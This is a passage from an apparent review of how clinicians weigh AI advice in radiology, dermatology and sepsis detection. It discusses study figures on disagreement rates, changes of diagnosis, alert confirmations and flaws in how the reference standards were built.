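The long wait also doesn't prove that the reporter overlooked something, because a normal report doesn't lead to a referral. Whether or not the tumour was visible, the patient usually waits until symptoms persist or another doctor orders a scan. *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, a study of 2,129 patients in Leeds, found a median of 204 days to diagnosis after a negative X-ray and 43 days after a positive one. The share of cancers diagnosed at stage I or II was similar in the two groups (33.5%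 and 29.8%). In LungIMPACT, the safety reviews may have shortened the wait for some of the 53.

The 53 against 22 result also doesn't show that the AI was the better judge, because the analysis included only people with cancer. The AI called 503 of the 558 X-rays abnormal and the reporters called 472 abnormal, but software that called every X-ray abnormal would have scored 558. The analysis leaves out false alarms, which are the reason a reporter should reject some of the AI's findings.

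The 22 people in the third row are better evidence of independent judgment. The reporters recorded an abnormality where the AI had found none, so they cannot have been copying it, although here too the abnormality may not have been the tumour.

### Errors that cause no disagreement

The AI and the reporter both classified the X-ray as normal for 33 people with lung cancer. These patients waited longest for a diagnosis. Their X-rays did not qualify for expert review because the two readings agreed.

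The AI and the reporters called the same X-rays normal more often than chance would produce. The AI called 55 of the 558 X-rays normal and the reporters called 86 normal. If those readings had been unrelated, both would have been normal in about 8 cases (55 × 86 ÷ 558), but both were normal in 33. Reporters called the X-ray normal in 60% of the cancers where the AI found nothing and in 11% of those where it found something.

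This pattern could arise because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, or because reporters search less carefully when the AI has marked nothing, as may have happened in the mammography experiments. The trial has no readings of the same X-rays made without AI, which would be needed to tell the two explanations apart.

Reviewing only disagreements is especially misleading as a test for nominal review. If Clinician D reads the same 1,000 cases as Clinician A and approves everything the AI recommends, including its 50 errors, there are no disagreements to review.

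| | Disagreements reviewed | Clinician's errors found | Errors hidden by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Clinician D | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The audit detects 10 errors by Clinician A and none of the 50 made by Clinician D. A hospital that ranked its clinicians by such an audit would place Clinician D first, even though Clinician D never judged a case.

The same problem is well known in evaluating laboratory tests. In guidance from 2007, the FDA warns that when two tests agree, "they may both be wrong". It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, even with a perfect reference standard. It tells investigators to also check at least some of the cases where the tests agree. Resolving only the disagreements can show which test is right more often, but not by how much.

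This affects some of LungIMPACT's figures. Woznitza and colleagues report a specificity of 40% for the AI on opacities, but they calculated it only from discordant X-rays. They left out the 65,065 X-rays on which the AI and the report agreed, including all those where both correctly indicated no opacity. The AI's specificity in ordinary use could therefore be much higher.

Checking a random sample of the agreed X-rays would reveal many kinds of shared error, but few missed cancers. With 33 such cancers among roughly 65,000 X-rays, a sample of 1,000 would contain one at most about half the time. A hospital could find missed cancers more efficiently by identifying patients from its cancer register and having blinded reviewers read their earlier X-rays, mixed with X-rays of people who stayed well.

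### An 84% disagreement rate on chest CT

A study of a different tool at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston found a much higher rate of disagreement. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared radiologists' reports on 650 chest CT scans with the output of FDA-cleared software that detects, locates and measures lung nodules. The radiologists had the AI's output when they wrote the reports. The reports differed from the output in some respect on 546 scans (84%).

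A thoracic radiologist with 21 years of experience then reviewed the 546 scans and agreed with the original report on all but two. The reporting radiologists therefore appear to have overridden the AI hundreds of times and to have been right almost every time. The German screening radiologists, by comparison, accepted about half of the warnings they received.

The reviewer's almost uniform agreement with the reports should be treated with some caution. There was only one reviewer, who was also an author of the study and saw the AI's output and the report together. A reviewer inclined to trust colleagues over software could easily have sided with the report on a borderline measurement. In the blinded London trial, reviewers rejected nearly two-fifths of the disputed reports, although those disputes were between people.

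Bias is less likely to explain the most obvious errors. On 50 scans, the dispute was over which lobe of the lung an important nodule was in, which a specialist can usually settle by looking. The software was evidently weak at parts of its task, so a careful radiologist using it would have had to disagree with it often.

The definition of disagreement also raised the rate. A scan counted as concordant only if the AI and the report matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules, and the study gives no margin for treating two measurements as equal. In 206 of the 546 discordant scans, the differences involved only nodules or details that would not affect the patient's care. Counting these scans as concordant lowers the disagreement rate from 84% to 52%.

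Even the 52% may include trivial differences. The researchers generally defined a solid nodule as actionable if it measured at least 6 mm, but two of their published examples of missed actionable nodules measured 4 mm and 2 mm.

*Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, a Korean study of X-rays from health screening, found that the AI and the report disagreed in 13.2% of cases. The researchers used a looser definition of agreement, which included reports that only partly matched the AI's findings or added others. Counting those cases as disagreements would raise the rate only to 14.7%, so the low figure is probably due more to the software and to how few of the people screened had anything wrong.

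The Boston figures rule out wholesale copying, because the radiologists' reports so often differed from the AI's output. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues infer that many radiologists probably did not rely on the AI. The reports don't show whether the radiologists examined its findings and rejected them or never looked at them. Radiologists in the American chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, so neglect is a realistic possibility. A radiologist who ignores the software can still judge every scan independently, but won't benefit when it finds a nodule the radiologist missed.

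## Dermatology: changes of diagnosis after AI advice

Several dermatology experiments used sequential reading, so unlike the English chest X-ray and Boston CT studies, they can show whether the AI changed clinicians' minds. The clinicians worked from photographs, many taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reveals structures just below the skin's surface.

For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Participants diagnosed images in sets of 28, with four examples of each of seven kinds of pigmented lesion, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common, slow-growing skin cancer) and ordinary moles. After each first diagnosis, the participant saw one of four kinds of support.

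| Support | What the participant saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | A percentage for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI risk of malignancy | A single percentage | No improvement |
| Similar images | Images the AI had retrieved, with known diagnoses | No improvement |
| Crowd probabilities | The share of earlier human raters who chose each diagnosis | Rose |

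The crowd's percentages also helped, so participants may have responded to the AI partly as they would to any well-informed second opinion. They took more than three times as long with the similar images as with the AI's probabilities, and came to ignore the images.

### Beneficial and harmful switches

A beneficial switch replaces a wrong first diagnosis with the right one, and a harmful switch does the reverse. A change from one wrong diagnosis to another leaves accuracy where it was. Therefore

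final accuracy = first accuracy + beneficial switches − harmful switches

with each term as a share of all diagnoses. The AI's probabilities raised accuracy by about 13.4 percentage points, so beneficial switches exceeded harmful ones by 13.4 per 100 diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues give this net gain without the two separate counts, but their other figures limit what the counts could be. Participants changed 14.7% of the diagnoses they were confident about and 37.5% of the others. If half of all diagnoses fell into each group, they changed about 26 in every 100.

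| Per 100 diagnoses | If no switches were harmful | If as many as possible were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 13.4 | 19.7 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 6.3 |
| Wrong to another wrong diagnosis | 12.6 | 0 |
| Net gain | 13.4 | 13.4 |

On these assumptions, participants abandoned at most a tenth of their correct first diagnoses (6.3 of 63.6) and corrected between 37% and 54% of their wrong ones. In nearly all the changes, participants switched to the AI's top-ranked diagnosis.

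The aided participants were still no better than the AI. Because every set had equal numbers of the seven lesion types, the fair comparison is the AI's average accuracy across the seven categories, which was 77.7%. Tschandl and colleagues did beat the AI, with 81.0%, when they pooled the diagnoses of three to five people and averaged the result with the AI's probabilities. Berger and colleagues, whose data include 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a lesion, similarly favour combining independent judgments over giving people advice. A hospital that pooled judgments this way would also have a record of what each clinician thought without the AI.

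### Experience and confidence

The least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses, and the experts, who had more than ten years of dermatoscopy experience, changed 14.7%. When experts disagreed with the AI's top choice, they switched to another diagnosis 29.8% of the time if they were confident and 53.9% if they were not. The least experienced tended to accept contrary advice even when they were confident.

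Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if it was faster than the participant's own average. They did not ask participants about their confidence. A slow answer might equally mean that the image was difficult.

Experts gained 13.4 percentage points on the diagnoses they were unsure of and lost 0.7 on the rest. The researchers conclude that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 15 experts, whose result on confident diagnoses is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 5.4. An average near zero can also result from equal numbers of beneficial and harmful changes of diagnosis. If so, experts would do better to learn which disagreements with the AI deserve a second look.

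### Misleading probabilities

In a further test with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues rearranged some of the AI's percentages to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis. The median participant gained 9.5 percentage points with the ordinary output and lost 6.3 with the misleading output, to which every experience group was susceptible.

Nobody can correct an error by adopting wrong advice, so this loss consists almost entirely of harmful switches. It probably understates the harm a real product's errors would cause. A random wrong diagnosis is often implausible, such as a blood-vessel growth in place of a melanoma, but software usually confuses lesions that look alike.

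The two medians can also be used to estimate roughly how much faulty advice would cancel the benefit. If a share x of the advice were faulty, the average effect would be 9.5(1 − x) − 6.3x, which reaches zero when x is about 60%. An AI could therefore be wrong quite often and still raise average accuracy, although a missed melanoma counts the same as a misnamed harmless spot in that average.

### The same advice from a better and a worse system

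Groh, Badri and colleagues tested whether doctors respond to how accurate an AI has been in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). Their participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who examined photographs of 46 skin diseases, mostly inflammatory-looking conditions such as eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis. For each photograph, the doctor typed up to three diagnoses. If the AI's suggestion differed, the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or leave the list unchanged.

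The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to either a real model with 47% accuracy or a version of it in which they had replaced most of the errors with correct answers, raising its accuracy to 84%. They did not tell the doctors how accurate either system was, but revealed the correct diagnosis after every image so the doctors could learn from experience.

On the eight main diseases, the weaker system raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. The stronger system added roughly another eight percentage points. Primary-care doctors who used the stronger system were four percentage points more accurate than dermatologists without AI.

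On 236 images, both systems gave the same suggestion. Dermatologists accepted it in some form in 40% of cases when it came from the weaker system and in 47% when it came from the stronger one. For primary-care doctors, the figures were 54% and 61%. The images and the advice were identical, so the difference must come from what the doctors had learned about each system. Relying more on the stronger system is sensible, and it shows that the doctors were not simply approving everything. But it does not show that they could spot individual errors, since they may have accepted more of the stronger system's wrong suggestions as well as more of its right ones.

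When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with it in fewer than 2% of cases. Groh and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors rarely override themselves when they are right. But that rate covers all cases, including those where the doctor's leading diagnosis was already wrong. Only about 27% of dermatologists' leading diagnoses were correct to begin with, so they could have abandoned up to 7% of their correct diagnoses. Primary-care doctors started at 13% and could have abandoned up to 15% of their correct diagnoses. When all three of a doctor's own diagnoses were wrong, dermatologists put the wrong suggestion first in 10% of cases and primary-care doctors in 14%. These changes did not reduce accuracy, but the doctors still followed bad advice.

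The order of the buttons affected doctors' final diagnoses. The option to rank the AI's suggestion first appeared at the top of the list for half the doctors and at the bottom for the other half. Those who saw it at the bottom chose it nine percentage points less often. Among dermatologists, the final accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 12 points lower with that layout, a larger difference than the weaker system's nine-point benefit. Two hospitals with the same AI and equally careful doctors could therefore record quite different rates of switching if their layouts differed.

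### Differences by skin tone

About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, which Groh and colleagues defined as the two darkest of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale. Without AI, both specialists and generalists included the right diagnosis among their three about four percentage points less often for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was seven points for primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients.

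Both AI systems were about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but the weaker one widened the primary-care doctors' accuracy gap between the two by five percentage points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary-care doctors know less about what they can rule out on dark skin, and so are less able to judge the AI's suggestions.

The gap between light and dark skin also widened on the more lenient score, which counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the final list. Adding a wrong suggestion cannot lower that score, so the gap must have widened because, for dark skin, the AI less often suggested the right diagnosis when it was missing from the doctor's list, or doctors more often rejected it. Rejection is the more likely explanation, because the AI was equally accurate on both groups and the doctors' own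 lists more often lacked the right diagnosis for dark skin. If so, the doctors under-relied on the AI, which could not have been detected by testing the AI alone. A hospital would have to compare how often doctors accept correct advice for patients with light and dark skin.

### Explanations, confidence and trust

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) gave 116 clinicians images of melanomas and moles in three rounds at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in the third. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as thick branching lines, and outlined them on the image.

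| | No AI | AI | AI with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the AI by about 18%, but the change in accuracy and the increase in agreement with wrong diagnoses could both easily be due to chance.

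If the AI was right on 81% of the images, which was its balanced accuracy in testing, the agreement rates suggest that clinicians agreed with about 80% of its correct diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. The corresponding values of d′, which measures how well clinicians told right advice from wrong, are 0.52 and 0.46. Explanations apparently made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI, but no better at recognising its errors. Clinicians also trusted the AI equally whether it reported strong or weak evidence for its diagnosis, although weak evidence was a reason for doubt.

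The 63% includes mistakes that the clinicians would have made unaided. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), experts who diagnosed lesions without AI influence were much less accurate on images that AI models had misclassified, and they recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas. Chanda and colleagues have the clinicians' unaided diagnoses and have released their data, so other researchers could count how many correct diagnoses the clinicians abandoned.

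A later experiment from the same group partly revises the result on accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant gain. This time the AI was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation. But the round with explanations always came second, so seeing the images again may have contributed to the gain.

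The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With the plain AI, the dermatologists made an average of 19.6 fixations when their diagnosis differed from the AI's and 14.2 when it matched. Disagreement may have prompted them to look more closely, or the images may have been harder. The study had no round without AI to separate these two explanations.

Tschandl and colleagues had earlier used explanations differently. They noticed that their AI gave unusual weight to the skin around the lesion when diagnosing actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. A lecturer then told 189 medical students to look for sun damage there, and their accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. The students saw no AI output while answering, so deference cannot explain the gain, but practice might have contributed because they were repeating a test they had just taken.

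### In the clinic

There is much less evidence from real clinics on whether AI changes dermatologists' minds. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists treating patients in Germany but did not examine its effect on their decisions. Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* that in 2024 the FDA authorised DermaSensor, the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care. They also cite a reader study from *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), in which AI improved the diagnoses of health professionals other than dermatologists by 16.5% across 128 skin conditions. This fits the earlier finding that less specialised clinicians have much to gain from AI, but the professionals were again judging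 photographs.

The most informative clinical evidence comes from *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), which covers the first 1,230 lesions that a hospital department in north-west England assessed with an AI called DERM, starting in November 2024. When the AI recommended discharging a patient, a dermatologist checked the images remotely. The AI had given a diagnosis in 311 of the remotely reviewed cases, and the dermatologists sent 80 of these (26%) to the clinic anyway. Four of those were cancers that the AI had classified as benign.

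These reviewers evidently did not approve every discharge. As with the rejected warnings in German breast screening, there is no figure for how many of the 231 patients they discharged had cancer.

The other patients went straight to a dermatologist, who could see the AI's diagnosis. Of the 318 lesions later biopsied in this group, the AI gave the exact diagnosis for 91 and the dermatologist for 196. The dermatologists therefore replaced a wrong AI diagnosis with the right one in at least 105 of the 227 cases the AI got wrong (46%).

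This shows that the dermatologists did not copy the AI's diagnoses wholesale, but it overstates how much they resisted its advice. The AI is designed to be cautious and may label a lesion "melanoma" when it estimates only a small chance of one. A dermatologist who then writes "mole" and takes a biopsy has rejected the label but still acted on the warning. The dermatologists also recorded no diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

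Earnshaw and colleagues worry that so many inexact labels could mislead dermatologists, and propose showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign". This might protect independent judgment but make the advice less useful. In the 2020 experiment, showing only a probability of malignancy did not improve accuracy across seven diagnoses, though the researchers thought it might help with a yes-or-no decision such as whether to biopsy.

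*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said they would be more likely to biopsy a benign-looking lesion if an AI classified it as malignant. In the same survey, 73% said a benign result from the AI would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was malignant. These are stated intentions, but participants in the 2020 experiment behaved similarly. They changed their answer from benign to malignant at an average AI probability of malignancy below 25%. A needless biopsy leaves a scar, while a missed melanoma can kill, so a dermatologist who disregards many correct benign results may be judging well, even though a simple rate of under-reliance would count each of those decisions as a failure.

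### What a photograph leaves out

A dermatologist in a clinic can feel whether a lesion is rough or firm, ask whether it has changed or bled, and compare it with the patient's other moles. The doctors in Groh and colleagues' experiment had only one photograph per case, which the researchers give as one reason for the doctors' low accuracy. Both melanoma experiments also omitted the patient's details.

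A clinician who sees only the photograph has few grounds for disagreeing with an AI that has analysed the same photograph. Clinicians may therefore switch diagnoses more often in these experiments than they would with the patient in the room. Some overrides also happen in clinics that could not happen in a reader study. Suppose the AI calls a mole benign, but the patient says it has doubled in size since spring, and the dermatologist removes it. If the laboratory finds no cancer, an auditor would record a needless override, even though the decision was sound.

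More information does not guarantee a better diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 physicians to reconsider suspicious lesions they had examined in person months before, without telling them that the patients had been theirs. Using images, basic patient details and the AI's probabilities, the physicians named the exact diagnosis in 75.0% of cases, compared with 55.6% originally. They also changed 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions from removal to monitoring. The study included only lesions that surgeons had removed, so any second look would tend to reduce removals. The physicians also never reconsidered the cases without AI. Still, the result suggests that what they had learned in the examination room was not decisive.

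The experiments also don't test how clinicians choose which lesions to examine, because the researchers chose them in advance. A patient may come in about a spot on the arm when the dangerous one is on the back. DERM does not assess patients with four or more lesions, or lesions that are ulcerated, covered by hair or on the palms and soles. A dermatologist who finds a melanoma that nobody photographed has exercised independent judgment, but measures based on switching or overrides would not count it because there was no AI advice to accept or reject. To measure this judgment, a clinic would need to record which lesions the dermatologist added to the examination, and which findings from touch or history led the dermatologist to depart from the AI's advice in each case.

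## Sepsis: confirming or dismissing alerts, and adapting treatment advice

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have no test for it comparable to the biopsy a dermatologist can order when doubting an AI's diagnosis of a skin lesion. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or being discharged to hospice care. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' electronic records and alerts staff when the risk of sepsis looks high. A doctor or nurse then has to decide whether the alert is right, usually in the middle of other work.

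### A reference standard built from doctors' orders

Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) note in *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* that a blood culture, the standard test for microbes in the blood, takes too long and misses too many cases to guide treatment. Researchers therefore decide afterwards, from the records, which patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a common definition, a patient has sepsis if their score on a standard measure of organ failure rises by at least two points and someone suspected an infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from an order for a culture and antibiotics.

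The second part describes what the clinicians did. If nobody suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, nobody orders antibiotics, so the patient counts as not septic. Patrick Lyons, an intensive care doctor in Oregon, made this point in a talk summarised in AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* (2024), and added that the competing definitions give very different numbers of cases.

The official time of onset is also doubtful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases of sepsis and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. If a doctor confirmed an alert at that point, colleagues would also start treatment then, but an auditor using the patient's official status at that moment would count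 the confirmation as a mistake.

### What clinicians did with 28,243 alerts

Johns Hopkins, a hospital group in Maryland and Washington, D.C., introduced an alert called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) at five hospitals between 2018 and 2019. When the software flags a patient, an icon appears in the clinician's patient list. Clicking it opens a page with the reasons for the alert, estimated probabilities of severe sepsis and death, and the treatments given so far. The page prompts the clinician to record whether the patient currently has sepsis.

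By March 2020, the software had screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 28,243 of the flagged visits (89%). They did so within three hours of the alert for 73% of visits, assuming that figure is a share of all flagged visits. They confirmed sepsis in 10,644 of the evaluated visits (38%). They had confirmed it in 5,388 (71%) of the evaluated patients whom the researchers later classed as septic.

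Unlike the German breast screening records, which lacked any count of cancers after rejected warnings, the Johns Hopkins figures include outcomes after dismissals, so we can calculate how clinicians responded to false alerts. If 5,388 is 71% of the septic patients evaluated, the total was about 7,590. The other figures follow by subtraction.

| Later classification | Evaluated | Confirmed | Dismissed |
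|---|---|---|---|
| Septic | about 7,590 | 5,388 (71%) | about 2,200 (29%) |
| Not septic | about 20,650 | about 5,260 (25%) | about 15,400 (75%) |
| All | 28,243 | 10,644 (38%) | 17,599 (62%) |

Confirming a true alert is following correct advice, and confirming a false one is following wrong advice. The measure of how well clinicians told them apart is therefore

d′ = Z(71.0%) − Z(25.4%) = 0.55 − (−0.66) = 1.2

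The 25% and the d′ are new calculations from the Johns Hopkins researchers' counts, and the researchers did not publish either figure. Clinicians who confirmed every alert, dismissed every alert or clicked at random would have had a d′ of zero, so as a group these clinicians did more than a nominal review. Their d′ is also well above the value of about 0.4 implied by the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, though those datasets covered only cases in which the person and the AI had first disagreed.

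However, a d′ of 1.2 doesn't prove that clinicians assessed the patients, because the alert page displayed the software's own probabilities. A clinician who never examined the patient, but confirmed high-probability alerts and dismissed the rest, would also have confirmed more true alerts than false ones. To rule this out, an investigator would have to compare how clinicians responded to true and false alerts that showed the same probability.

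The figures also cover only flagged patients. The software missed 1,772 of the 9,805 septic patients, and clinicians who had come to depend on it might have been slower to recognise sepsis in them, much as mammogram readers overlooked cancers that their software had not marked. TREWS prompted clinicians for an evaluation only when it raised an alert, so its records don't show whether this happened.

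### How clinicians' own orders can raise the score

The Johns Hopkins researchers identified sepsis with a more careful rule than most, which excludes organ failure that another illness explains. But the rule still requires orders that indicate a suspected infection, so a clinician's response to the alert can affect whether the patient counts as septic.

A doctor's response to an alert helps determine whether the patient counts as septic, and therefore whether the response counts as correct. If a doctor confirms an alert on a patient with low blood pressure and orders cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, even if the low blood pressure had another cause that the rule failed to detect. If another doctor dismisses the alert on a similar patient and orders nothing, that patient counts as not septic and the dismissal counts as correct, unless a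 colleague later suspects an infection.

Nobody knows how often this happened. The table shows how much it would matter if it had affected 1,000 patients in either group, or in both.

| Assumption | Septic patients confirmed | Non-septic patients confirmed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classification is right | 71% | 25% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 dismissed patients had sepsis that no one recognised | 63% | 27% | 0.9 |
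| 1,000 confirmed patients counted as septic only because of the orders | 67% | 29% | 1.0 |
| Both | 58% | 30% | 0.7 |

Even in the last row, clinicians do better than chance. The true figure could also be higher than 1.2, because the researchers classified the whole hospital visit, while clinicians responding to TREWS judged whether the patient had sepsis at that moment. A doctor who correctly answered "no sepsis" on Monday would be marked wrong if the patient developed it on Wednesday.

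A simpler worry is that many confirmations required no judgment because the patient was already being treated for sepsis. The researchers' separate analysis of dismissals partly addresses this. It excluded patients with an antibiotic order before the alert, and clinicians still confirmed the alert for 1,751 of the remaining 2,463 septic patients, again 71%. Some of those patients may have had cultures or other tests under way, so a colleague may already have suspected sepsis.

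### Dismissals in the evening and at night

Those 2,463 patients all received antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or left for another hospital or hospice, so they probably had a serious infection. Clinicians dismissed the alert for 712 of them. They were more likely to dismiss it when the patient lacked typical symptoms of sepsis, was younger or was severely ill in general. They were less likely to dismiss it in the emergency department or if they had recently used the tool.

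It was also more likely between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. than during the day shift, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Dismissing an alert because the patient has no fever can be a considered decision, even if it turns out wrong, but the time of day is harder to defend as a reason. The researchers suggest that busy clinicians may have found it quicker to dismiss an alert than to confirm it and complete the documentation that follows. But different people work at night, with fewer colleagues to consult, so workload may not be the whole cause.

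Because the analysis included only septic patients, it can't show whether evening clinicians judged alerts less well. They may have dismissed more alerts, both true and false, without being any worse at telling them apart. Similarly, clinicians who had recently used the tool wrongly dismissed alerts for fewer septic patients, but perhaps only because they confirmed more alerts overall. Adding the non-septic patients to the analysis would answer both questions, and Johns Hopkins has the data to do it.

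### Faster treatment and fewer deaths

Septic patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner than other septic patients with alerts, after adjustment. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, also credits TREWS with reducing deaths from sepsis. The evidence on deaths also comes from comparing patients whose alerts clinicians promptly confirmed with those whose alerts they didn't, without random assignment.

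In the analysis of dismissals, clinicians more often dismissed alerts on severely ill patients, who are more likely to die regardless of how the alert is handled. The confirmed group would therefore have had fewer deaths even if confirming alerts made no difference. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but not for what a doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record.

The finding about faster antibiotics has a similar problem. A doctor who has concluded that a patient has sepsis will probably confirm the alert and order antibiotics within the same few minutes, and might have reached that conclusion without the alert. Johns Hopkins and two of the researchers also receive a share of the revenue from the company that licenses TREWS.

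A randomised comparison avoids these problems. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran one with a competing alert from the records company Epic. Patients whose doctors and pharmacists received the alerts got antibiotics sooner. Healthcare IT News reported this result in an interview, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. The result is good evidence that showing the alerts can speed up treatment, but not that clinicians assessed each alert rather than simply treating whoever the software flagged.

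### A model that learned from clinicians' suspicions

Hundreds of American hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 several times an hour. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They measured how well the model ranked patients by risk (its AUC), using progressively earlier scores.

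| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that clinicians were testing for or treating sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs in the last row were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate in the blood rises when organs get too little oxygen). In 85% of hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had placed such an order before the patient met the definition. Before clinicians placed one, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Of all patients, 4.9% had sepsis, so a flagged patient was no more likely than anyone else to have it.

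The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) interprets this as a sign that the model was responding to the tests and treatments patients received. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient was on antibiotics. A model can learn during training that patients on antibiotics often turn out to have sepsis, which is true but of little use to the doctor who prescribed the antibiotics.

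Some of the fall occurred because a record contains less information early in a stay. To account for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and other background details but none of the clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so perhaps 0.09 came from having less and earlier data and the other 0.06 from losing the clinicians' orders.

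Mirugwe wrongly describes the model's AUCs as shares of patients, saying it "identified" 87% of cases, or 53% when only scores before a blood culture counted. At Michigan's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of septic patients over the whole stay and 20% before any sign of testing or treatment.

### Agreement with an echo

When a clinician's own order leads to an alert, the clinician's agreement with that alert provides very little confirmation. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient, estimates a 40% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture. The order raises the patient's score, which triggers an alert.

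In the Michigan data, the alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 3.7 over the whole stay. If the doctor treats it as independent evidence of that strength, the odds rise from 0.67 to 2.5, which raises the probability of sepsis from 40% to 71%. But if the score rose only because of the doctor's order, the alert adds nothing to what the doctor already knew, and the probability should stay at 40%. Raising it would count the doctor's own suspicion twice, a mistake related to that of radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment, who counted the same shadow twice.

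This also undermines agreement as a measure of influence. In the mammography experiments, a high rate of agreement raised the worry that radiologists were copying the software. But a sepsis alert may depend on the clinician's own decision. A hospital could find that its doctors agreed with most alerts and suspect automation bias, even though the doctors had made up their minds before the alerts appeared. Recording the time of each order and alert would help to distinguish automation bias from earlier independent judgment, at least when a doctor's suspicion was strong enough to lead to an order.

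Alerts are most useful when they catch what clinicians have missed. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* covers an earlier evaluation in which the model caught sepsis that a clinician had missed in only 7% of septic patients, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Epic replied that the model was meant to find these hard-to-recognise patients, and that each hospital must choose a threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.

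### Ignoring an alert and judging it

Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in Connecticut, received more than 140,000 Epic sepsis alerts in the first ten months of 2023, and staff acknowledged 13% of them. A Yale nurse practitioner gave these figures in a webinar that AgileMD summarised. AgileMD sells eCART, which Yale adopted in place of Epic's system, so it had a reason to publicise them.

The 13% can't be compared directly with the 89% of TREWS alerts that clinicians evaluated, because the two figures count different things. The Johns Hopkins researchers counted hospital visits, and one evaluation at any time was enough for a visit to qualify. The Yale researchers counted alerts, which can recur for the same patient. If a patient sets off eight alerts during one visit and a nurse responds to one, the rate is 12.5% by the Yale method and 100% by the Johns Hopkins method.

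Low acknowledgement rates are often attributed to alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, uses the term to mean that as alerts multiply, clinicians tend to both override more of them and think less carefully about each one. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert within three hours if their unit had received many in the previous day. According to EHRIntelligence, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

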